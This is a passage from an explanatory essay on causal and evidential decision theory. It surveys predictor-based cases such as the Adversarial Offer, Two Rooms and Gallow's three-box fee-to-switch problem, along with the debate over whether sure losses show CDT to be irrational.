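| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

You trust the predictor, so you will take the bet. If you think it more likely than not that she foresaw you pressing, pressing then has the higher expected value under CDT, and you lose $0.50 for certain. Ahmed calls this a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. You would have gained $0.50 by taking the bet and not pressing, if she had foreseen that you wouldn't press.

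Schwarz points out that your opinion about the forecast should change as you deliberate. If you come to think that you won't press, you will also come to think that the predictor foresaw this. Pressing, worth −$0.50, and not pressing, worth $0.50, both appear to be ratifiable. Permissive CDT therefore seems to allow the sure loss, while best-equilibrium CDT forbids it whatever you believed at the start. Schwarz counts this as a reason to prefer the best-equilibrium version. He adds that permissive CDT may also avoid the loss, because it is unclear what you would have believed had you acted otherwise. If you would have refused the bet after not pressing, you would have got $0, so pressing is not ratifiable.

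Pruss (2025), in *More decision theory stuff*, raises a similar question with a simpler case. A nearly perfect predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes, A or B, she expected you to take. People like you take A 75% of the time, and A carries a $10 fee. By CDT's formula, A is worth about $65 after the fee and B about $25, so you should take A and pay the fee. Pruss finds this absurd, since you will almost certainly get the $100 either way. A commenter suggested ignoring any prior evidence about your choice and choosing the best ratifiable option, which is B.

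Pruss replied with a case in which that rule does badly:

| | She foresaw A | She foresaw B | She foresaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take A | $100 | $150 | $0 |
| You take B | $140 | $90 | $0 |
| You take C | $0 | $0 | $1 |

If you suppose you will take A, B looks better, and vice versa. Only C is ratifiable, so under the rule you take C and collect $1. To show this must be wrong, Pruss lowers the payoffs. A now pays $51 and B pays $50 if the predictor foresaw either of them. This makes A ratifiable and clearly the best choice. But C is unchanged, and every other payoff has shrunk or stayed at zero. If C is not worth taking when the other options pay less, it cannot have been worth taking when they paid more.

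Best-equilibrium CDT has a partial answer if it counts stable indecision as well as ratifiable options. Suppose you lean 60% towards A and 40% towards B, and the predictor can do no better than guess in the same proportions. A and B are then worth $120 each, so remaining undecided between them is better than taking C. This answer fails if she can foresee how your indecision will end. Schwarz concedes in *Decision problems without equilibria* that some problems have no ratifiable act and no stable state of indecision, and he is not sure what CDT should recommend in them. So the step-by-step advantage in the coin case relies on a version of CDT with unsolved problems.

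### Four principles of consistency

With these two versions of CDT in hand, Schwarz asks how far choosing a plan and carrying it out can come apart. He considers agents who are ideally rational, keep the same basic desires and receive no relevant information about the world between their choices. He distinguishes four principles, which he labels DC1 to DC4:

- **DC1:** If a plan is choosable, it is implementable.
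- **DC2:** If a plan maximises expected utility, each of its acts does so once you have performed the earlier ones.
- **DC3:** If a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it is still choosable at any later point, provided that you have followed it so far.
- **DC4:** If a plan maximises expected utility on the supposition that you will follow it, then each of its acts does so on the same supposition, once you have chosen the earlier ones.

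DC2 fails on any version of CDT. If you expect to take one box in Newcomb Insurance, the plan "two boxes, bet inaccurate" has the highest expected utility, about $175, but only because you don't expect to follow it. Once you have taken both boxes, you think the opaque one is empty, so betting inaccurate no longer looks good. DC4 avoids this problem by evaluating the plan on the assumption that you will carry it out.

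Best-equilibrium CDT violates DC1, as the coin case shows. It does not violate DC3 there. For that, Schwarz constructs a problem called Two Buttons, in which you decide whether to press one button and then whether to press another. A predictor whom you trust completely has forecast both choices and wired the buttons accordingly:

| Plan | She foresaw you pressing only the first | She foresaw anything else |
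|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

At the start, the only ratifiable plan is to press both buttons, for $10. Pressing only the first would bring $12, but if you settled on that plan, pressing neither would look better, at $15. Once you have pressed the first button, pressing neither is no longer possible, so stopping there becomes ratifiable. Pressing the second button is also ratifiable, but it brings $10, while stopping brings $12. Under best-equilibrium CDT, you therefore stop, even though pressing both was the only plan you could have chosen at the start.

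Permissive CDT avoids this problem because pressing the second button is still ratifiable and therefore allowed. Schwarz proves that permissive CDT always satisfies DC3. If a plan does at least as well as every other plan, on the supposition that you follow it, then it does at least as well as the plans that begin the same way, and those are the only alternatives left once you have performed its first acts. Best-equilibrium CDT requires more than ratifiability, and an option that was not ratifiable at the start can become ratifiable when one of its rivals is no longer available.

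For DC4 he needs two further assumptions. The first is that you are always certain what you would go on to choose if you did a given thing now. The second is that if you are certain you will do one thing now and another later, you are also certain that doing the one now would lead you to do the other later. He thinks the first assumption often holds, because you can usually work out what a rational successor would do, but it fails when two later options would be equally acceptable and you don't know which you would pick.

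| | Permissive CDT | Best-equilibrium CDT |
|---|---|---|
| DC1 | Holds, with rare possible exceptions | Fails (the coin case) |
| DC2 | Fails | Fails |
| DC3 | Holds | Fails (Two Buttons) |
| DC4 | Holds on the two assumptions | Holds on the two assumptions |

Schwarz calls the possible exceptions to DC1 bizarre. In these cases, you don't know which of several equally good continuations you would pick, and leaving the choice open is worth more than any of them. Setting such cases aside, he argues that best-equilibrium CDT violates DC1 only where being able to choose a whole plan is bad news about your options, as it is with the coin.

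DC3 is the most popular formulation in the literature, but Schwarz doubts that it should be. It concerns your attitude to a plan while you are carrying it out, even if carrying it out is irrational. If you would never rationally have pressed the first button as part of a plan to press both, it is unclear why your opinion of that plan should stay the same after you have pressed it. DC1 expresses the more natural idea that you should be able to carry out a plan you could rationally choose.

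In the comments on Schwarz's post, Gallow objected that CDT violates DC3 and DC4 in his own case of three boxes and a fee to switch. He assumed that some plan must be permissible at the start, and that such a plan must avoid the fee. But CDT requires you to pay the fee whichever box you have taken. If Gallow is right, CDT fails even the weaker requirement that at least one plan be permissible both to choose and to carry out.

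Schwarz replied by distinguishing choosing an act from performing it. On his view, you cannot rationally choose any of the plans in Gallow's case, so the case contains no rationally choosable plan that goes wrong later. You can only remain undecided until something other than a rational choice, perhaps an unconscious process, settles what you do. Gallow answered that some acts must still be permissible to perform in such a case, even if none is permissible to choose, and that DC3 seems false if it also covers acts that are only permissible to perform.

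Schwarz agreed that this broader principle appears to fail in Gallow's example. He found that it also fails in Psycho Insurance if the predictor cannot foresee how indecision ends. He does not think these failures are serious, because the abandoned plan is never the best one according to CDT. But permissive CDT satisfies DC3 in the hardest cases only because those cases have no choosable plan to which the principle could apply.

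Adding a coin to Gallow's case would give the agent a plan they could choose, and Schwarz admitted that this comes close to a real violation. He replied that the result of the toss is new information, which his principles exclude. If you toss a coin to pick a box and don't learn the result, you should not pay to switch, but once you learn which box you have, you should pay, whichever it is. Schwarz conceded that it is odd for this information to make such a difference.

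## Paying to avoid one's own next choice: the Adversarial Offer

A CDT agent in Newcomb Insurance gets less than she could have, but she can still expect to gain money. Oesterheld and Conitzer designed the Adversarial Offer as a case in which she loses money she could have kept by declining the offer.

A seller has two closed boxes, which cost $1 each. The buyer may buy one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller forecast what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy, so if she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes hold $3. She is right 75% of the time, and he knows this. He has no coin or other device whose outcome she cannot predict. After the price of the box, he stands to gain or lose these amounts:

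| | She foresaw box 1 | She foresaw box 2 | She foresaw no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| He buys box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| He buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that she predicted his choice and left that box empty. His expected gain is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so if he follows EDT, he buys nothing.

CDT uses his probabilities for the forecast without conditioning on what he does. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that she foresaw him buying box 1, box 2 and nothing. Box 1 is full unless she foresaw him buying it, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. Box 2's chance is p₀ + p₁. Since the three probabilities add up to 1:

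(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀ ≥ 1

Two numbers that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below one half. So at least one box has an even chance or better of being full, and for that box:

U(buy it) ≥ 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

CDT therefore recommends buying a box whatever he believes about the forecast; his beliefs affect only which one. Once he has paid, he will treat the purchase as evidence, agree with the seller that the box is probably empty, and wish he had chosen differently.

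The two-boxer in Newcomb's problem could say that the box was already empty and she took the most she could get. The buyer has less of an excuse, because he could have kept his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that the seller makes a profit, so people would have a reason to set up offers like hers. This weakens the defense of CDT that nobody will ever meet Newcomb's predictor.

A causalist can still object to the figure of −$0.25, because it is an average calculated from probabilities conditional on the purchase, and the two theories disagree about whether those are the right probabilities for judging a choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a second stage, in which the loss is certain.

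### Twenty cents on Monday

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that if he pays her $0.20, she will not offer them. She has not tried to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

```
Sunday       Monday            Tuesday

forecast --+-- pay $0.20 ..........................  -$0.20
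           |
           +-- decline ----+-- buy a box ..........  -$0.25 (average)
                           |
                           +-- buy nothing ........   $0
```

If he declines, he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. He may not yet know which one, but he knows it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25. Paying $0.20 is cheaper, so he follows CDT and pays. This guarantees him a loss, though he could have kept all his money by turning down both offers. This is a *diachronic* Dutch book, one whose offers come at different times.

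An outside predictor can fill the boxes instead of the seller and give them to the seller closed, so that the seller knows no more about their contents than the buyer does. This avoids the objection, raised by some people, that a Dutch book proves nothing if the bookmaker knows more than the customer.

Monday's payment is sensible given what the buyer will do on Tuesday, so any mistake lies in buying the box. An EDT agent who knew he would be following CDT by Tuesday would pay too. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and beliefs, gets the Monday offer. If both follow CDT, the wife pays $0.20 to keep him away from the boxes. The seller would rather they refused, since the seller expects to make $0.25 on Tuesday.

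In Newcomb's problem and its transparent version, defenders of each theory could attribute the change of mind to an event, either the forecast or the sight of the boxes. No such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her forecast on Sunday, so the buyer can't affect what is in the boxes on either day, and he learns nothing about them overnight. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that his two verdicts differ only because CDT treats a present choice differently from past and future ones.

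Ahmed's complaint that CDT uses evidence unevenly fits this case well. On Monday the buyer looks at Tuesday's purchase as an observer would and treats it as evidence of an empty box, but on Tuesday, when the purchase is his own option, he no longer counts it as evidence.

On Monday, he could also use CDT's formula to rank whole courses of action. Suppose he is sure that the seller foresaw a purchase and thinks she is equally likely to have foreseen either box. Declining the opt-out and buying a box is then worth $0.50, whichever box he buys. Declining both the opt-out and the boxes is worth $0. Opting out, which is what he ends up doing, ranks last at −$0.20.

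Being able to bind himself on Monday would not help him much. The seller has already made the forecast by then, so CDT would have him bind himself to buying a box. He would avoid Monday's certain loss of $0.20, but he would still make the bad purchase and, if the seller foresees bound purchases as well as free ones, lose $0.25 on average. CDT would have him commit to buying nothing only if he could do so before Sunday, while his commitment could still influence the forecast.

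### Being hard to predict

The seller needs very little accuracy to run this scheme, although a causalist may object that nobody could forecast a CDT agent well enough. The buyer will take one of the two boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in the box she expects him to leave. He still believes he has at least an even chance of getting $2.10 for $1, so he buys. His actual chance is 45%, so he loses an average of 5.5 cents per purchase.

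Most people are at least that predictable. Even in rock-paper-scissors, where players try to be unpredictable, they fall into patterns that others can exploit. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it had lost.

The causalist could say that a buyer whom the seller can predict is not following CDT, because following CDT includes outwitting her. But if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly, however it works. The causalist would then have to say that no such program could follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. They also want a theory that can advise predictable agents.

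### Tossing a coin

If the buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller could not predict, he would have an even chance of finding $3 and would make $0.50 on average. But CDT does not require him to toss the coin, because under CDT the toss is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the better one. He will consider tossing only if he values both boxes exactly equally, and even then he may break the tie another way, such as always taking the left box. The seller can also break the tie herself by adding a cent to one box.

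For the same reason, a CDT buyer on Tuesday would not pay a cent for the coin, though it would improve his average result by $0.75. Ahmed argues against CDT using a case in which a randomising device is for sale. Lu defends CDT in *On Dicing with Death* by questioning both the adversary's extraordinary power of prediction and the role of the device.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, explains why a causalist might reasonably be indifferent to such a coin. Applied to the boxes, his point is that the one you were about to buy is already full or empty, and the coin gives you an even chance of doing better if it is empty and of doing worse if it is full. When you think the two equally likely, you have no reason to want the coin. This explains CDT's verdict well, but someone who has watched many buyers open empty boxes will still want the coin.

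Some causalists would require the buyer to randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several ways in which the seller could respond:

- She leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that he will randomise. This is not reliable, because a buyer who thinks that she expects a coin toss will think both boxes are probably empty, and CDT will then tell him to keep his dollar.
- She watches him, and takes the money out of both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing now *causes* the boxes to be empty, so by CDT's own standard it is worth about −$1. He never tosses, and is back with the original offer.
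- She leaves the boxes empty if she predicts randomising, but raises the prize according to how likely he thinks it is that both are empty.

The last of these could work as follows. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that both boxes are empty. At least one box must then have a 25% chance or better of being full. If the prize is $5, he expects to gain at least $0.25 from that box after paying the $1 price, so he buys it. A seller who correctly predicts 90% of the people who simply pick a box pays out $0.50 per sale on average and keeps the other $0.50. But she has to know a good deal about his beliefs, which may change while he is deciding.

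The seller who watches for coin tosses resembles the earlier predictor who left the box empty for anyone with a commitment device. A causalist may find such a seller contrived. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that seeing a buyer toss a coin, or even detecting that he is reciting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe" in his head, is no less realistic than predicting his choice.

### Staying undecided

None of the buyer's options is ratifiable. If he settles on box 1, box 2 has at least a 75% chance of being full, so it is worth at least $1.25. If he settles on box 2, the same is true of box 1. If he settles on buying nothing, the seller probably foresaw that and filled both boxes, so each is worth at least $1.25.

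Schwarz defends CDT by objecting that Oesterheld and Conitzer apply it to the beliefs the buyer has before he starts to deliberate. Since Schwarz allows only ratifiable choices, he thinks the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, each box has an even chance of being full, and the buyer can expect to make $0.50. He then has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday, and he does better than an EDT agent, who buys nothing and gets nothing.

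But an undecided buyer still does something on Tuesday. Schwarz describes two ways to understand this in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*. Indecision may be a distinct state of mind that ends when a process below conscious reasoning selects an act by chance. Or it may just be the agent's uncertainty about what she will do. Ahmed's objection to Arntzenius's version of the idea is that if you are indifferent between two acts and yet fairly confident that you will do one of them, you seem to have given up your agency. Schwarz replies that a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay can resolve to eat from one, and will then be confident about what it will do while still liking both equally. He also accepts that agency may be reduced in unstable problems, where you control whether you are undecided but have only probabilistic control over which act you then perform.

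For the buyer, it matters a great deal whether the seller can predict this process. If she guesses its result correctly with probability a, his average gain is:

(1 − a) × $3 − $1

He breaks even when a is two thirds. Paying $0.20 on Monday is worth it only if a is above about 73%. In the original story, her accuracy is 75%, so Schwarz's buyer avoids an expected loss only if that figure doesn't apply to people who remain undecided. Rock-paper-scissors players probably often feel that they are picking at random, but a program can still beat them.

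If the buyer *can* foresee how her indecision will end, Schwarz finds that she has no ratifiable choice and no stable state of indecision. He thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying one of the boxes, and if she will buy nothing, she needn't pay on Monday. Buying nothing is surely right, but it is hard to see how a causalist could reach that conclusion, since it is the only option that CDT's formula never ranks first.

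Schwarz also allows for a different view, on which rationality neither permits nor forbids any option. A buyer who expects to end up with a box should then pay the $0.20. Schwarz is not sure how bad that would be. He would be more troubled if CDT permitted both steps of a sure loss, but on his account it never permits buying the box. However, it also gives the buyer no guidance on Tuesday.

### Having no exact probability

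The argument that one box must be worth at least $0.50 depends on the buyer having a single set of probabilities for the forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he could instead consider several sets, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. If each box has a 25% chance of being full on its worst set, buying either is worth −$0.25, while buying nothing is worth $0. He buys neither box on Tuesday, so he also declines to pay on Monday.

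He can do this and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where taking both is worth $1,000 more on every set of probabilities and so also has the better worst case. Buying a box from the seller has no such advantage over declining, because he loses a dollar if she foresaw that purchase. The causalist's dominance argument therefore does not commit him to buying.

This solution conflicts with a principle some philosophers hold, that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two bets, one on an event and one against it, if the odds are good enough. The seller's boxes are roughly such a pair, since whenever one is empty the other is full, and the cautious buyer refuses both. The solution also depends more on his caution than on his lack of exact probabilities. Another rule for people with several sets of probabilities permits any option that comes out best on at least one of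 them. Buying nothing never does, so under that rule he would have to buy a box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer regard imprecise beliefs as one of the more promising ways to change CDT. They also discuss a version of CDT in which the agent follows on Tuesday whatever plan it would have committed to earlier. This avoids the certain loss but doesn't change the agent's choice in the single offer without an opt-out. They consider the Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT.

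### Does a sure loss show irrationality?

Critics of CDT had constructed a sure loss for it before the Adversarial Offer, in Ahmed's Psycho Insurance. Best-equilibrium CDT avoids that earlier loss by not pressing the button, but the buyer in the Adversarial Offer has no ratifiable option.

Schwarz also finds less conflict between plans and choices in Psycho Insurance than one would expect from the payoffs. If the predictor can foresee how indecision ends, the only stable attitude to the four plans is an even balance between pressing and not pressing, taking the bet either way. Both plans are causally dominated, but they include the bet, which the agent will want to take later. If the predictor cannot foresee how indecision ends, a balance between the two plans *without* the bet becomes stable. But an agent who has settled on pressing or not pressing would still take the bet when it was offered.

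Causalists might question whether a Dutch book matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books, and that it would be odd to accept such arguments for expected utility but not against CDT. Spencer (2021) rejects CDT in *An argument against causal decision theory*, but does not think that a sure loss is enough to refute it. He illustrates this with a variation on Newcomb Insurance that he calls Ahmed's Insurance.

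The transparent box now holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if the predictor foresaw you taking it alone, and a debt of $50 if she foresaw you taking both. You then bet on her accuracy at the same odds as before:

| Plan | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet accurate | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet inaccurate | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet accurate | −$15 | −$15 |
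| Two boxes, bet inaccurate | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose that at first you think the possible contents are equally likely, and that the predictor is right 90% of the time. Taking both boxes is then worth $10 more than taking one, whatever you are going to bet. Once you have chosen your boxes, betting that she was right is worth $30 more than betting that she was wrong, whichever you took. If you make both of these choices, you are certain to lose $15, while another plan would have guaranteed you a gain of $25.

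Spencer treats your earlier and later selves as two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each has an option that CDT ranks higher whatever the other does, but both would prefer the result they would get if they both gave up those options. The two selves want the same total but value the plans differently, because the later one has more evidence about the box. Spencer sees nothing irrational in either choice, so he concludes that a rational agent can take a sure loss.

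### Two Rooms

Spencer's own argument uses a case he calls Two Rooms (others have called it Two Doors). In Room 1 you get $35. In Room 2 you meet the Frustrater, a reliable predictor whom Spencer and Ian Wells introduced in an earlier paper. She lets you take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes, A and B. If she predicted you would take a particular box, that box is empty and the other holds $100. If she predicted you would take the envelope, each box holds $50.

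CDT's values for A and B always add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the $40 envelope. Before you enter, you know that you won't take the envelope and that the Frustrater will probably have left your box empty. If she is almost never wrong, Room 2 is worth close to nothing to you. Even with a much less reliable Frustrater, Spencer calculates a value of only $26. So you go into Room 1 and take $35, although you could have had $40 for certain by taking the envelope in Room 2.

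This violates what Spencer calls the Guaranteed Principle. According to the principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision with an option she knows would pay a certain sum to a decision in which every option pays the same smaller sum. Spencer supports this by arguing that extra options cannot make things worse for someone who will choose well among them. The principle does not apply to people who expect to choose badly. For example, someone with a brain lesion that made her pick terrible options would be right to avoid having them.

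Choosing Room 1, like paying $0.20 on Monday, is reasonable for someone who will follow CDT afterwards. Spencer thinks the mistake is being disposed to follow CDT in Room 2. He argues that a rational agent never needs to protect herself from her own way of choosing.

The Prisoner's Dilemma does not help the causalist here. If you think A and B are equally likely to hold the $100, a plan to take either box is worth $50 and a plan to take the envelope is worth $40. Both your earlier and your later self rank every plan that goes through Room 2 above Room 1. The Monday buyer was in the same position, since he ranked opting out last. A causalist can still say that you do not control your later choice when you pick a room, but she can no longer attribute the bad result to your two selves valuing the plans differently.

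Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, replies that the Frustrater case gives you too little evidence to assign an exact probability to what is in each box. You may know from the Frustrater's record how often she is right about people who take box A, but not how likely she is to have predicted that you would take it. CDT needs this second probability. Borchert argues that without it, CDT gives no verdict on the case and so does not make the envelope irrational. He accepts that CDT's formula then gives no verdict on Newcomb's problem either, though a causalist can recover two-boxing by adding the dominance principle. To reach the envelope, and so the better room, the causalist also needs a rule for choosing without exact probabilities, and the cautious rule could work.

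Solomon keeps exact probabilities and changes the attitude to risk. He uses a theory of Lara Buchak's that gives less weight to an option's better outcomes when they are uncertain. In his example, a chance p of doing better than some amount counts only as p². Suppose you think it 50% likely that the Frustrater foresaw the envelope and 25% likely that she foresaw each box. Your chance of getting at least $50 from box A is then 75%, and your chance of getting $100 is 25%:

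Value of box A = 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

Box B has the same value, so you take the $40. If you foresee this, you enter Room 2 and satisfy Spencer's principle. Solomon says that causalists who think such caution is irrational can dismiss the appeal of the envelope as a familiar mistake about risk. He admits that they have no equally ready explanation of what seems wrong with choosing Room 1, and mentions that a plan-based version of CDT might help.

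Solomon's defence of taking the envelope depends on what you believe when you choose. If you become confident that you will take the envelope, you will also think that the Frustrater probably predicted this and put $50 in each box, which makes a box look better. Solomon assumes that the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and follows this deliberation until it settles. You are then indifferent between all three options, with a probability of about 85% that you will take the envelope. He takes this to show that taking the envelope is both rational and likely.

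It is less clear that the defence gets you into Room 2. If you will take a box about 15% of the time, and nine out of ten of those boxes are empty, entering gives you a 13% chance of nothing. Under the same rule for risk, that reduces the value of Room 2 to about $30, so you should take the $35 in Room 1. The defence works if you are sure you will take the envelope, but by CDT's standard you could not stay sure of that and still want to take it.

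Caution of this kind helps only a little against the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who thinks each box has an even chance of being full values it at 0.5² × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 and doesn't buy. But if he decides to buy nothing, the chance that each box is full rises to at least 75%, and a box is then worth about $0.69 even under the cautious rule. The seller can also raise the prize to $4.50. At least one box is then worth $0.125 or more to him, whatever he believes about the forecast, and if she is right 80% of the time, she makes ten cents per sale on average.

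*Frustration and Delay* describes a case with larger sums in which an agent following CDT pays to choose sooner. One of two boxes holds $1,000,000 and the other is empty. You may take either box now, or you may accept a free $1,000 and choose between the same boxes in five minutes. A brain scan has already established which box you will end up with, and the million is in the other one. By CDT's formula, at least one box is worth $500,000 or more if you take it now. But the formula treats a choice in five minutes as an event to predict, and you predict that you will pick the empty box, so waiting is worth about $1,000. CDT therefore recommends turning down the $1,000 and choosing at once. You will almost certainly get the empty box either way, but if you choose now, you also lose the $1,000.

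## Three boxes and a fee to switch

In the Adversarial Offer and Two Rooms, the bad outcome results from a choice in which no option is ratifiable, so a causalist can reply that CDT never recommended the step that caused it. Gallow designed a case where that reply fails. The step that loses money in his case is a choice between two options, and one of them has the higher value by CDT's formula whichever you expect to take.

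He begins with a single choice, which he calls Utility Cycle. You must take one of three closed boxes, A, B and C. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has guessed which box you will take and left it empty. She has put $100 in the next box (B follows A, C follows B, and A follows C). The remaining box contains a bill for $100, which you must pay if you take that box.

| | She foresaw A | She foresaw B | She foresaw C |
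|---|---|---|---|
| You take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| You take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| You take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

When the predictor is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two boxes. Whichever box you take therefore has an 80% chance of being empty, a 10% chance of holding the money and a 10% chance of holding the bill. An EDT agent values each box at $0, so she is indifferent between them.

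For CDT, let a, b and c be your probabilities of taking A, B and C:

U(A) = $70 × (c − b)

U(B) = $70 × (a − c)

U(C) = $70 × (b − a)

If you are sure you will take A, then A is worth $0, B is worth $70 and C is worth −$70, so you should take B. But once you are sure you will take B, C looks best, and once you are sure you will take C, A looks best. So far this is ordinary decision instability. Gallow, who defends a revised form of CDT, thinks you should be indifferent between the three.

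### Taking one box away

Now suppose that C is not on offer, although there is still a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly foresaw you taking it. B pays $100 more than A if she foresaw A or B, and $200 less if she foresaw C:

U(B) − U(A) = 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70

B is $70 better than A whatever you expect to do, so B is ratifiable and A is not. By the same reasoning, C is $70 better than B when only those two are available, and A is $70 better than C when only those two are. An agent who follows CDT and chooses between two boxes at a time therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C.

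These verdicts need only a weak principle, which Gallow calls Minimal CDT: if one of two options has the higher causal expected utility whichever you choose, you must choose it. Causalists who disagree about unstable cases generally accept this principle, but it alone conflicts with two plausible rules.

The first rule is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Adding an irrelevant option to a menu should not make an impermissible choice permissible. In a story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner offered steak or chicken asks for the steak, then switches to chicken when he hears there is also fish. A CDT agent seems to violate the rule in the same way. If some box, say A, is permissible when all three are on offer, it is still forbidden when the only other box is B.

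The second rule is that if it is permissible to leave A behind when you choose among all three boxes, it should also be permissible when you must first accept or refuse A and then choose between B and C. Gallow calls this *normal-form extensive-form equivalence*. He limits it to agents who are certain that they will stay rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected.

CDT breaks this rule too. If you refuse A, you will then prefer C to B, so your first choice is in effect between A and C, and CDT requires you to take A. If you are offered B first instead, you know that refusing it would lead you to A, so you must take B. CDT thus forbids you to refuse either A or B when it is offered first. But when all three boxes are offered at once, you can take only one, so if any choice is permissible, it must be permissible to leave at least one of A and B behind.

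### Sixty dollars for a box you could have had free

A man who orders chicken when he hears about the fish is odd, but he loses nothing by it. Gallow next describes a case where this kind of oddity costs money. You now choose through an assistant, who will fetch the box you name, and the predictor has forecast which box the assistant will finally bring. You name A. The assistant then offers to bring B instead for $60, and C is no longer available.

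Let a be your probability of keeping A. The chance that the predictor foresaw A is 0.8 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.7a. The chance that she foresaw B is 0.8 − 0.7a, and the chance that she foresaw C is 0.1. So:

U(keep A) = −$100 × (0.8 − 0.7a) + $100 × 0.1 = $70a − $70

U(switch to B) = $100 × (0.1 + 0.7a) − $100 × 0.1 − $60 = $70a − $60

Switching is $10 better for every value of a, so under CDT you pay, even though you could have named B in the first place. Knowing about the offer beforehand makes no difference, because you will also accept the assistant's offer of C for $60 if you start with B, or of A for $60 if you start with C.

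After the fee, you have an 80% chance of losing $60, a 10% chance of gaining $40 and a 10% chance of losing $160, so you lose $60 on average. An EDT agent keeps whichever box she named and breaks even on average.

Here are the three courses open to someone who will follow CDT when the offer comes:

| | She foresaw you ending with A | She foresaw B | She foresaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name A, switch to B | $40 | −$60 | −$160 |
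| Name B, switch to C | −$160 | $40 | −$60 |
| Name C, switch to A | −$60 | −$160 | $40 |

Each figure is $60 less than the figure for the same final box in the first table. Naming B and keeping it therefore pays $60 more than naming A and switching to B, whatever the predictor foresaw. The other two courses are likewise worse than naming the final box at the start and keeping it, so every course that CDT permits is causally dominated.

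None of the three looks best once you have settled on it. If you expect to name A and switch to B, the predictor probably foresaw B, and you would then do better to name B and switch to C. If the predictor foresees everything you do, an even balance between the three is stable at this first stage, and worth −$60. Schwarz argues that even indecision is unstable here, but he counts the contents of the box you hand back instead of the box you end up with.

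Schwarz points out that if the predictor could not foresee how your indecision would end, each of the three forecasts would be equally likely whichever box you ended up naming. Switching would then gain you nothing, so you should not pay the fee. Gallow rules out this case by stipulating that the predictor is 80% accurate however your deliberation went.

### Paying for the order of the menu

A CDT agent will also pay to have the same boxes offered in a different order. In Gallow's Pay or A, you start by deciding whether to pay $60. The host offers you B first if you pay and A first if you don't.

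```
--+-- pay $60 ---- B on offer --+-- take B
  |                             |
  |                             +-- refuse --- choose A or C
  |
  +-- keep $60 --- A on offer --+-- take A
                                |
                                +-- refuse --- choose B or C
```

You already know that you will take B on the upper branch, because refusing it would lead you to A, and that you will take A on the lower branch, because refusing it would lead you to C. Your first choice is therefore between B with a $60 fee and A without one. The assistant gave you the same choice, and under CDT you should again pay.

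You could reach B on the lower branch by refusing A and then choosing B over C. Whatever the predictor foresaw, this would pay $60 more than what you actually do. But you wouldn't follow through, because once A was gone you would choose C.

### Did the predictor give CDT agents worse boxes?

When two-boxers end up poor in Newcomb's problem, causalists reply that the predictor gave them less to choose from. Gallow thinks causalists can't give that reply here, because the boxes always hold the same three things: nothing, $100 and a bill. Someone who is indifferent between any two boxes never pays to switch, and so makes more money over many trials than someone who does, in the same circumstances.

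Schwarz answers that the reply returns in a less obvious form. Suppose the predictor never errs and onlookers can see into the boxes. The first player follows EDT. The predictor has foreseen that she will name A and keep it, so A is empty and B holds $100. The second player follows CDT. The predictor has foreseen that she will name A and switch to B, so A holds the bill for $100 and B is empty. When the assistant offers the switch, the CDT agent is right to pay $60 to get rid of the bill. The EDT agent has an empty box and turns down the chance to get $100 for $60.

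Schwarz denies that the CDT agent brought this on herself by naming A, because the EDT agent also named A and only the predictor's arrangement of the boxes differed. He accepts that, strictly speaking, CDT agents have no worse options at the first stage, but thinks the setup still disfavours them.

This explains why a CDT agent ends up poorer than an EDT agent, but not why she ends up poorer than she had to, given what was in the boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist could point out that, among people who found the same contents, two-boxers did better. Here, among people facing an empty B and a bill in A, those who named A and switched are down $60, while those who named B and kept it have lost nothing. To defend paying the fee, the causalist has to compare only people who have already named A, among whom those who switch do better than those who don't.

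### When is an extra box irrelevant?

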